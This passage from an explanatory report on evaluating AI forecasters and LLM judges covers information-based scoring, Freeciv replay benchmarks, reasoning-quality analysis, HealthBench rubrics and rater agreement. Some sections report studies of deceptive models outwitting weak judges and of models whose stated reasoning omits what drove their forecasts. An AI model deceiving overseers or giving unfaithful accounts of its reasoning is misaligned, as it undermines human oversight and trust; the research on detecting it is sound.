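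However, shared information is not always useful. Several large models scored higher than human reviewers on GEM. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeated strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When the researchers removed credit for those points, the human reviewers scored highest.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question. They show a language model two answers and ask whether both came from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Their score, TVD-MI (total variation distance mutual information), is

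share of real pairs recognized + share of false pairs rejected − 1

This is the same calculation as the skill score for rises and falls in "Trend judgement", and random guessing again scores 0. The method relies on a theorem that altering an answer cannot by itself add information about the answer's source, so distorting an honest answer should not raise its expected score.

Robertson and Koyejo tested whether TVD-MI could distinguish pairs of faithful answers from pairs in which one answer was misleading or careless. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a faithful pair gets the higher score, where guessing would give 0.5. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on nine sets of translations and summaries. An LLM judge that used the same model and was also given the source material did worse on eight of the nine. On peer reviews, which are closest to the judgements a forecaster makes, TVD-MI reached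 only 0.54.

The theorem covers people who alter what they know, but not people who add material because others will probably include it. For example, a reviewer could list every number in a paper to increase the overlap with other reviews. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this could raise the score while making the review worse, but did not test it.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a score with the same formula as GEM on questions from 85 fields. A small language model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. Judges did worse than random guessing when they rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the score could still detect deception by models over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues also retrained a model they had trained to deceive, using the score as the reward,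 and this restored most of its lost truthfulness.

If all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are provably an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by misreporting its beliefs while the others are honest. If their prior beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately the best strategy when there are many models and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. The proof does not show that the models' beliefs are true.

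Errors that similar models share therefore count as information. Suppose two copies of a model always name the same year for a future event, and across many questions their answer is equally likely to be any of ten years. Seeing one copy's answer raises the probability of the other's from 10% to 100%, so the score is log 10, even if every answer is wrong. Two independent experts who always knew the right year would score the same. Xu and colleagues warn that, in a related case, GEM could unfairly rank GPT-4o first if GPT-4o wrote all the reviews used for comparison.

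### Replaying a simulated world

A computer game can provide the missing outcomes. A researcher can save the game, change one thing and play on, then reload the save and play without the change. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used complex simulations in an earlier program because nobody can rerun real history. Hundreds of people predicted how the simulations would turn out.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this for language models with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its state up to 210 turns later. Distant forecasts can also be tested this way, because the computer can play those turns quickly. In the longest forecasts of how much money a civilization would have, the model gave a 10% chance that the amount would fall below a certain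 level, and about half the outcomes did.

For causal questions, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and let the changed game continue. They then compared each model's original forecasts with those it made when given information about the change. For both changes, this information brought all nine models' forecasts closer to what happened in the changed game, but the average improvements were only between 0.013 and 0.062.

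A control test with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Adding a condition with no content left its Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 compared with 0.169, but the real condition about the republic made it much worse, at 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", though it may have responded badly.

Chance can also make two replays differ. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers, then scoring forecasts against how often the event happened. This would give a close estimate of the event's true probability, which a single real outcome cannot provide.

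The main doubt is whether skill in the game carries over to the real world. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set strategies, whereas real governments and companies adapt. Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. These figures come from ordinary forecasts, so they don't show whether models that are good at predicting the effect of 500 gold would also be good at predicting the effect of a larger FDA budget.

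Alexander gives a reason to expect some transfer. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but causal questions may be harder than ordinary ones by a similar amount in both. Testing this directly would require causal questions about the real world with known answers. Randomized trials can provide some, such as the effect of a drug on patients, but researchers cannot randomly assign election results to countries.

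## Qualitative analysis of a forecast's reasoning

Some forecasts never meet an outcome, and a forecast that turns out right may rest on a false explanation. An evaluator can instead turn to qualitative analysis and read the reasons that come with the forecast. This covers at least three practices. Suppose a model predicts that the FDA will approve more biosimilars next year because more patents will expire:

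- Describing faults: a reader looks for particular errors and omissions. For example, the explanation may overlook that a company must also apply to the FDA and pass its review.
- Marking against fixed criteria: a reader checks every explanation against the same list, such as whether it uses past approval totals and whether it considers evidence against a rise.
- Judging overall quality: a reader gives the whole explanation one rating, such as 4 out of 5 for how persuasive or useful it is.

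When a forecast has no outcome to check, evaluators can judge its reasoning instead, on the premise that people who reason well should also forecast well. If so, a good explanation is some evidence for a forecast about the next century, or about a law that Congress never passes. Researchers can test this premise only on questions that have resolved, and must then assume that it holds for the others.

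### Scoring sixty reasoning patterns

The largest test comes from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, who used a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The participants gave probabilities and could add written reasons. The method has five steps:

1. Select the explanations. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This reduced 424,764 explanations to 55,463. Many of the others were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast".
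2. Define the patterns. The researchers described sixty features of reasoning in plain language and predicted for nearly all of them whether they would go with better or worse accuracy.
3. Score the patterns. GPT-4o read the question, its resolution rules, the date, the probability and the explanation. It gave each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the explanations cost about $400.
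4. Combine the scores. A regression method called LASSO gave each pattern a weight, and set the weight to zero if the pattern added little. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the remaining fifth, so that no explanation was scored with weights fitted to its own question.
5. Compare the combined score with accuracy. For a single forecast, accuracy was the Brier score of the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts, minus the forecaster's own Brier score. If an event happened after the others had said 60% and the forecaster 80%, the result is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

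For whole forecasters, the researchers averaged the pattern scores and a similar accuracy measure over a season. These are five of the patterns, with the results for forecasters:

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Reasons that fit the stated probability | Better | Better |
| Timing | Use of the time left before the deadline | Better | Better |
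| Extreme Confidence | Claims that an event will or will not happen | Worse | Worse |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation reduced to a simple one | Worse | Worse |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | Complaints that the situation is too complex to forecast | Worse | Better |

Of the 36 patterns that had a clear relation to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. The last row shows one of the two exceptions.

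### How well the patterns predict accuracy

The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. Older methods, which mostly count words in categories such as emotion or time, correlated at 0.06 and 0.39.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. With r = 0.19, such a relation with the score accounts for 3.6% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. If both measures followed a bell curve and two forecasts were chosen at random, the one with the better-scoring explanation would be more accurate about 56% of the time. For two forecasters, the figure would be about 67%.

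Luck limits how well any measure can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, but much of it averages out over a season. In a comparison across seasons, the patterns predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record from the previous year (0.16 against 0.13). The previous year's record was clearly better at predicting a forecaster's overall accuracy (0.70 against 0.55). Analyzing the reasoning is therefore most useful when a forecaster has no record yet.

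The score identifies weak forecasts better than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. The largest gain among forecasters was also at the bottom, although accuracy kept rising further up.

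Part of the signal may come from the probability rather than the reasoning, because GPT-4o was given both. The pattern with the largest weight, Forecast and Rationale Align, compares the two. The weights are also hard to turn into advice. For single forecasts, Extreme Confidence counted against an explanation, but a similar pattern, Inevitable or Impossible, counted in its favor.

### What human readers reward

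In the tournament's last season, other participants rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist of good forecasting practice. They had forecast the same questions themselves. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings with the pattern scores on the same 5,190 explanations, and then repeated the comparison on a second study with 42,809 explanations. The figures are correlations with accuracy:

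| Measure | Tournament, single forecasts | Tournament, forecasters | Second study, single forecasts | Second study, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern score | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Average human rating | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, the human ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. The gap between 0.50 and 0.40 for forecasters is less certain because it comes from only 141 people (p = 0.097).

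Length explains part of the human result. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating, but at only −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. (LLM judges often prefer longer answers too, as "Relevance and comprehensiveness" describes.) The raters favored many of the right features, such as concrete facts, but weighted them wrongly. Extreme Confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters because they saw the explanation but not the probability.

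GPT-4o could have learned in training how the tournament's questions turned out, which could have affected its pattern scores. The second study avoids this problem because its questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the tournament without refitting them, and the correlations fell only slightly from the original 0.19 and 0.51.

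In the same study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the patterns did. The raters judged how helpful an explanation was for revising their own forecasts. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with the patterns, so the two measures partly detect different things. Even so, the best weighted combination of the two would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

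### Better reasons without better forecasts

A correlation between reasons and accuracy doesn't show that improving the reasons would improve the forecasts. Careful people may write better explanations and also spend more time on their forecasts. The tournament's organizers randomly assigned some participants to training in probability, which allows a partial test. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group used more statistics, facts and recommended methods in their explanations, as the course had taught them to. But the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on the seasonal measure, where 0 is average).

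A language model's reasoning can also improve in readers' eyes without its predictions becoming more accurate. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the right to free expression. When they gave it an expert's step-by-step method, law students rated its reasoning more comprehensive, at 4.45 out of 5 compared with 3.95 without the method. It predicted 17 of 22 rulings correctly with the method and 18 without it.

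*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of prompts that tell models to use recommended techniques. Before correction for the number of tests, six prompts appeared to improve accuracy, and one written by a superforecaster appeared to reduce it. An evaluator who rewards signs of good reasoning may therefore see more of those signs without getting more accurate forecasts.

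### Do a model's reasons predict its accuracy?

Karvetski and colleagues analyzed only explanations written by people, half of which had 35 words or fewer. Some writers admitted to guessing or relied on a feeling, which helped identify weak forecasts. A model can write a long, orderly explanation for any forecast, so these warning signs may be rare in model explanations. Without being told the method, GPT-5.4 included 96% of the steps that the court's approach requires.

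Some benchmarks already score models' reasoning against fixed criteria. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes an LLM judge that scores forecasts from 1 to 5 on criteria such as the use of evidence and the treatment of uncertainty. On 170 events, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.42 points. In *TFRBench* (2026), a judge scores explanations of numerical forecasts on four criteria, including logical consistency. An explanation can score highly even if it cites different events from the reference explanation, provided that they are real and account for the forecast. Scoring by similarity to the reference could wrongly penalize such an explanation. A judge's agreement with human raters is still only limited reassurance, because human ratings may barely track forecast accuracy, as in the tournament.

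Two studies compared models' reasons with outcomes. In the court study, three law students read GPT-5.4's assessments alongside the court's reasoning and rated how comprehensive the assessments were. Across 60 assessments of the 22 cases, these ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with whether the prediction was correct. Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning carries essentially no information about whether the prediction is right.

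The sample is too small to firmly support that conclusion. With 60 assessments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, which includes the 0.19 for people's forecasts. The court also found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right as often as GPT-5.4 was when using the expert's method. If a model mostly predicts the usual result, whether it is right has little to do with its arguments.

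Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, tested six models on 120 questions that had already resolved, and limited their searches to articles from before a chosen date. In some settings the models also drew a causal graph, a diagram of the events they expected to influence the result. Another AI system had worked out afterwards which events mattered most. Chi and colleagues measured how many of the top five events appeared in a model's graph, and what share of its cited articles also appeared in the later account (all figures are percentages):

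| Setting | Key events, correct forecasts | Key events, incorrect forecasts | Relevant sources, correct forecasts | Relevant sources, incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph without search | 5.1 | 4.7 | – | – |
| Search without graph | – | – | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Search and graph | 10.8 | 8.0 | 62.6 | 48.0 |

Correct forecasts differed much from incorrect ones only when the models both searched and drew a graph, and the difference was mainly in the sources. Yet adding the graph to search lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models found relevant evidence but often failed to turn it into a good probability.

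These scores also depend on later accounts of what happened, so nobody could have computed them when the forecasts were made. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the events they checked in those accounts and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event.

### Did the stated reasons produce the forecast?

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Unfaithful reasons can still predict accuracy, and Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that people may also write justifications after making up their minds. But someone who reads an explanation to find out why a model made a mistake needs it to be faithful.

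In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its forecast. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, questions from OpenForesight along with news articles, then removed one article at a time. If an article influenced the forecast, removing it should also change the reasoning. In 460 cases, the removal moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did when the model answered the same prompt again.

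This figure is only a rough estimate of how often the reasoning is unfaithful. Sarfati and colleagues measured how much the wording changed, so they could have missed a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely". They also averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the five-point shifts could be due to chance.

Adding evidence gave a more favorable result. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article, written by another model, into the material for each of 489 questions. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The forecasts that cited the article were bad, but a reader could have seen which source to check.

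In another experiment, the researchers had a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched the one it gave after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two sets of questions based on Al Jazeera news. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Much of the written reasoning therefore accompanied an answer that the model would have given anyway. The reasons may still be correct, because a model can reach an answer at once and then describe the relevant evidence accurately.

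Sarfati and colleagues propose examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from them whether an answer would be right. When they removed or added an article, the size of the change in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.57 with the size of the change in the forecast. For changes in the reasoning after an article was removed, the correlation was 0.22. In the 107 cases where the wording hardly changed, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

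A probe can thus indicate that an explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't identify the missing reason. Training the probe requires resolved questions, so applying it to forecasts that will never resolve also depends on an untested assumption. Both forecasting models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Finding and testing faults

Reading a forecast's reasoning is most useful for finding out what kind of mistake the forecaster makes. Raina and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the court's judgments and found that the model repeatedly gave vague conclusions where the court was firm, relied too much on the findings of national courts, and weighed competing interests superficially.

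One case concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Türkiye. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful, but did not base its prediction on that assessment. It had emphasized a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later overturned. It also missed the practical point, accepted by the European court, that checking large numbers of loose pages would overburden prison staff. Marking the prediction right or wrong would not reveal these problems in its reasoning.

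A reader can also mistake missing information for a flaw in reasoning. The European court treated the restriction as lawful partly because neither side disputed its legal basis, but GPT-5.4 had not received the two sides' arguments.

A fault that an evaluator finds by reading a forecast's reasoning may have caused the forecast's error, and the evaluator can often test whether it did. To test whether the overturned ruling influenced GPT-5.4, the evaluator could delete it from the facts and ask for a new prediction, much as Sarfati and colleagues removed articles. If the predictions stayed the same across many such cases, overturned rulings would matter less than the model's explanations suggest.

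Reading a forecast's reasoning can help screen out weak forecasts before the outcome is known. The evidence for this is fairly good for human forecasts and much thinner for models' forecasts. In either case, passing the screen doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Two forecasters may cite the same approval totals and patent dates, make no factual errors, and still put the chance of a rise in biosimilar approvals at 55% and 80%. A reader can see that they weigh the evidence differently but can't tell whose probability is more accurate.

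## Ratings by people and by models: what agreement shows

When people rate the strength of a forecast's reasoning, or the relevance or originality of a company's plan, no later event will confirm their ratings. Evaluators usually defend these ratings by showing that several raters agree, or that an LLM judge agrees with people. This agreement is easy to overstate, and even perfect agreement doesn't show that the people were right.

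### Three ways to rate an answer

Suppose several models propose ways for a company to shorten its licence application for a new biosimilar. A person or an LLM judge can rate the proposals in three main ways:

- Overall score: the rater gives each proposal a number, such as 7 out of 10.
- Pairwise choice: the rater sees two proposals and picks the better one, or calls a tie.
- Rubric: the rater checks each proposal against a list of criteria, such as whether it names the slowest stage of earlier applications, and the evaluator adds up the points.

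Overall scores need the fewest ratings. Scoring ten proposals takes ten ratings, while comparing every pair takes 45. But raters may disagree about what a 7 means. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, but they can be inconsistent, as when a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 33 papers, also lists judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and panels that combine several judges' verdicts. Evaluators can add either to any of the three methods.

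### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics to test how well models answer health questions. The model must reply to the last message in each of 5,000 realistic conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries.

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each HealthBench conversation. A criterion may require the reply to include a certain fact or to avoid technical jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 different criteria. According to TechRound, each is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the reply misleads the user. GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each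 criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

For example, suppose a patient asks about a cut that is still swollen after six weeks, and two models reply:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor soon | 8 | Yes | No |
| Explains the signs of infection | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −6 | No | No |
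| Score | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

Reply B wins, although only reply A includes advice for the patient to see a doctor. If that advice were worth 10 points instead of 8, reply A would win by 10/19 to 9/19. The grader's verdicts would be the same in both cases.

A rubric therefore moves much of the judgement from the answer to the list of criteria. Someone still has to decide what matters and how much, but can do so before seeing any answers, and other experts can inspect and dispute the list. A rubric also allows very different replies to earn full marks, unlike a single reference answer. But it can be incomplete in the same way as a reference answer. If reply A also gave a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it would lose no marks, because no criterion covers doses, and a useful suggestion that the physicians hadn't thought of would earn none.

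The choice of criteria can greatly change how far apart two models seem. HealthBench has a version called Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, and another called Hard, which consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI published these results in 2025 (all figures are percentages):

| Model | HealthBench | Consensus | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 31.6 |
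| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |

On the full benchmark, o3 led GPT-4o by almost 28 points, but on Consensus it led by only four. The criteria that physicians agree on may be basic, and most models may already meet them. If so, the larger gap comes mostly from criteria backed by fewer physicians. An average score can also hide dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

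Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI and human health at the Icahn School of Medicine, warned that using a model as the grader "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* (2025). If both models classify a harmful treatment as safe, the grader won't penalize a reply that recommends it.

Some evidence suggests that different judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. One decision model, Jev Noul, got 92 HealthBench verdicts wrong. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. This supports Nadkarni's concern only indirectly, because it compares judges with one another rather than with the models they grade.

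A panel of model judges seems to offer only limited protection against errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median score of three judges from different developers, so that one unusually harsh or lenient judge has little influence. The median can't correct an error that two of the three share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three LLM judges repeated 73 of 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence. In the main comparison, the median never beat the most accurate single judge, although that judge had the advantage of being picked with hindsight.

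### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers good, and they give the same verdict on 90 of the 100:

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: bad | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but the raters would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. Both would say "good" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "bad" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

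kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When the first rater calls an answer bad, the second agrees only half the time, so their ratings would be a poor way to find bad answers. If each had called half the answers good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

A low kappa can also be misleading. Suppose two raters each call 99 of 100 answers good but disagree about which one is bad. They agree on 98 answers, yet kappa is about −0.01. With so few bad answers, we can learn little from the test about whether the raters can recognize one.

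In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a collection of pairwise comparisons that human experts had also judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

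Chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, probably explains only part of it. When they calculated raw agreement, they left out the comparisons that people had called ties, but they apparently included them in kappa. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap may come from judges and people disagreeing about when two answers are equally good.

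Good agreement on one set of questions doesn't guarantee it on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.47, but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28. JudgeBench's labels reflect objective correctness rather than preference. An evaluator who wants a judge for business proposals should therefore test it on business proposals.

Similar averages are even weaker evidence of agreement. If one rater gives two answers 0 and 2 points, and another gives them 2 and 0, their averages are equal but they disagree completely. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about college policy. People and GPT-5.4 rated its answers from 0 to 2, on whether they were correct and whether the retrieved documents supported them:

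| Quality | Human average | GPT-5.4 average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 |

Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 as half as serious as one between 0 and 2. GPT-5.4 and people gave almost identical average ratings for support, but often disagreed about individual answers. GPT-5.4 gave higher ratings than people did for correctness, and agreed with them only slightly more than chance would predict. The averages might be good enough for a rough estimate of how well supported the chatbot's answers were overall, but not for deciding which answers to correct.

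### More than one reasonable rating

Every disagreement between raters lowers kappa, even when both ratings are reasonable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from a Thai bar exam. Two examiners thought an essay's conclusion was acceptable, but one gave the essay 1 point and the other gave it 7. The first marked it down because it never mentioned Section 1023/1, the decisive provision, while the second thought the essay relied on that provision without naming it. Three language models gave the essay between 5.5 and 6 points.

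The two examiners' marks average 4, which neither examiner considered right. The models' marks are close together, but that doesn't settle whether a candidate has to name the provision, because the models may have applied the same interpretation of the marking rules.

When rating criteria allow several interpretations, a rater may consider more than one rating of the same answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Evaluators usually tell each rater to choose a single label, combine these choices into one "gold" label for each answer, and prefer the judge model that matches the gold labels most often.

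Forcing raters to choose one label hides that some of them find both reasonable. Suppose 100 people must say whether an answer is helpful. Twenty think only "helpful" is reasonable, 20 think only "unhelpful" is, and 60 think both are. If 48 of those 60 choose "helpful", it wins by 68 to 32. If only 12 do, "unhelpful" wins by the same margin. The gold label can therefore change even when the raters' opinions of the answer stay the same.

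An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as an equation. If raters make no careless mistakes, it reduces to

O = Fθ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each opinion (only "helpful", only "unhelpful", or both), F gives the chance that a rater with a given opinion will choose a given label, and O lists the share who choose each label. An evaluator who collects only single labels sees O and cannot work out θ from it without knowing F.

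This can lead an evaluator to choose the worse judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have a clear rating, that either rating is reasonable for the other 40, and that people who must choose one call all 40 unhelpful.

| Judge | Verdict on the 40 unclear answers | Errors on the 60 clear answers | Matches with gold labels | Reasonable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhelpful | 10 | 90% | 90% |
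| Second | Helpful | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The usual procedure selects the first judge, although it makes ten clear mistakes and the second makes none.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable, which they call a response set, and comparing judges' ratings with those sets. They tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The usual procedure selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected. This is the largest difference they report, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

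On a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option gives the same information as letting raters select both answers, provided that they always choose "maybe" when both are reasonable. The evaluator still has to decide how to treat the unclear cases. For example, a website that uses a model judge to filter toxic comments could remove a comment if at least half of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff a policy decision.

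With response sets, careless raters may accept every option, which would make almost any judge look good. Disagreement also doesn't prove that both ratings are reasonable. If the Thai marking rules require candidates to name the decisive provision, which someone can check, the second examiner made a mistake.

### LLM judges without a reference

For many open questions, an LLM judge has no reference answer and must rely on its instructions and its own knowledge. Its ratings may then change from one run to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every answer ten times at temperature 0.7, a setting that makes its word choice partly random.

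The most stable judges gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that judges' ratings varied between runs and, in the worst case, were almost arbitrary.

The ratings were also too close together. Each prompt in Girrbach and colleagues' study had a preferred answer and a rejected one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred answers usually scored above 8, but two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers an average of between 7 and 8. The result was many ties. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard (all figures are percentages):

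| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |

The longer scale produced fewer ties but more reversals. Ties can also make a judge's accuracy look better than it is. If a judge is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and undecided on the rest, breaking the ties at random gives it an accuracy of 65%.

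Girrbach and colleagues found that the probabilities behind a rating contain more information than the rating itself. Before a model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If these are 10% for 7, 60% for 8 and 30% for 9, the weighted average is

0.1 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.2

This score doesn't depend on which number the model happens to write, and it rarely produces an exact tie. On pairwise benchmarks, this method and a similar one improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points.

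Setting the temperature to 0 is a simpler remedy. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at this setting, compared with as little as 70% at a temperature of 1. But two judges that Norman and colleagues tested were highly consistent and still strongly influenced by the order of the answers (see "Relevance and comprehensiveness").

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores may change when an evaluator replaces the judge, even if the answers stay the same. So a model that scores 7.5 with this year's judge is not necessarily better than one that scored 7.0 with last year's.

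A more serious problem is that model judges often accept wrong answers when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in tests in three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. In some settings, adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the judges' verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human annotators.

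One likely reason is that a judge can't recognize an error it would make itself. In *No Free Labels* (2025), finance professionals graded 1,200 model answers. Without a reference answer, LLM judges agreed well with the professionals only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges reference answers written by experts largely solved the problem.

A reference doesn't always prevent generous ratings, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes several models taking a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o marked their answers with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis available, but it gave every model a higher score than the official committee did. Its marks for style and language were similar to the committee's, but it gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument, and it missed many weaknesses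 that the committee identified. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each total would therefore not have corrected its marks.

For questions with many good answers, a reference answer can make a judge worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests that varied what judges could see on seven benchmarks. A reference helped when a question had only one answer. For news summaries, showing the judge the original article helped, but adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit. The judge may have penalized summaries for differing from the reference, as a simple matching score would.

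The information given to the judges mattered more than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The effect also appeared in systems that revised their answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge hadn't been given the constraints that an answer had to respect, the final answers were worse than the first drafts. For an open question such as how to shorten a licence application, giving the judge the FDA's rules may therefore help more than giving it one expert's proposal.

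### From agreement to validity

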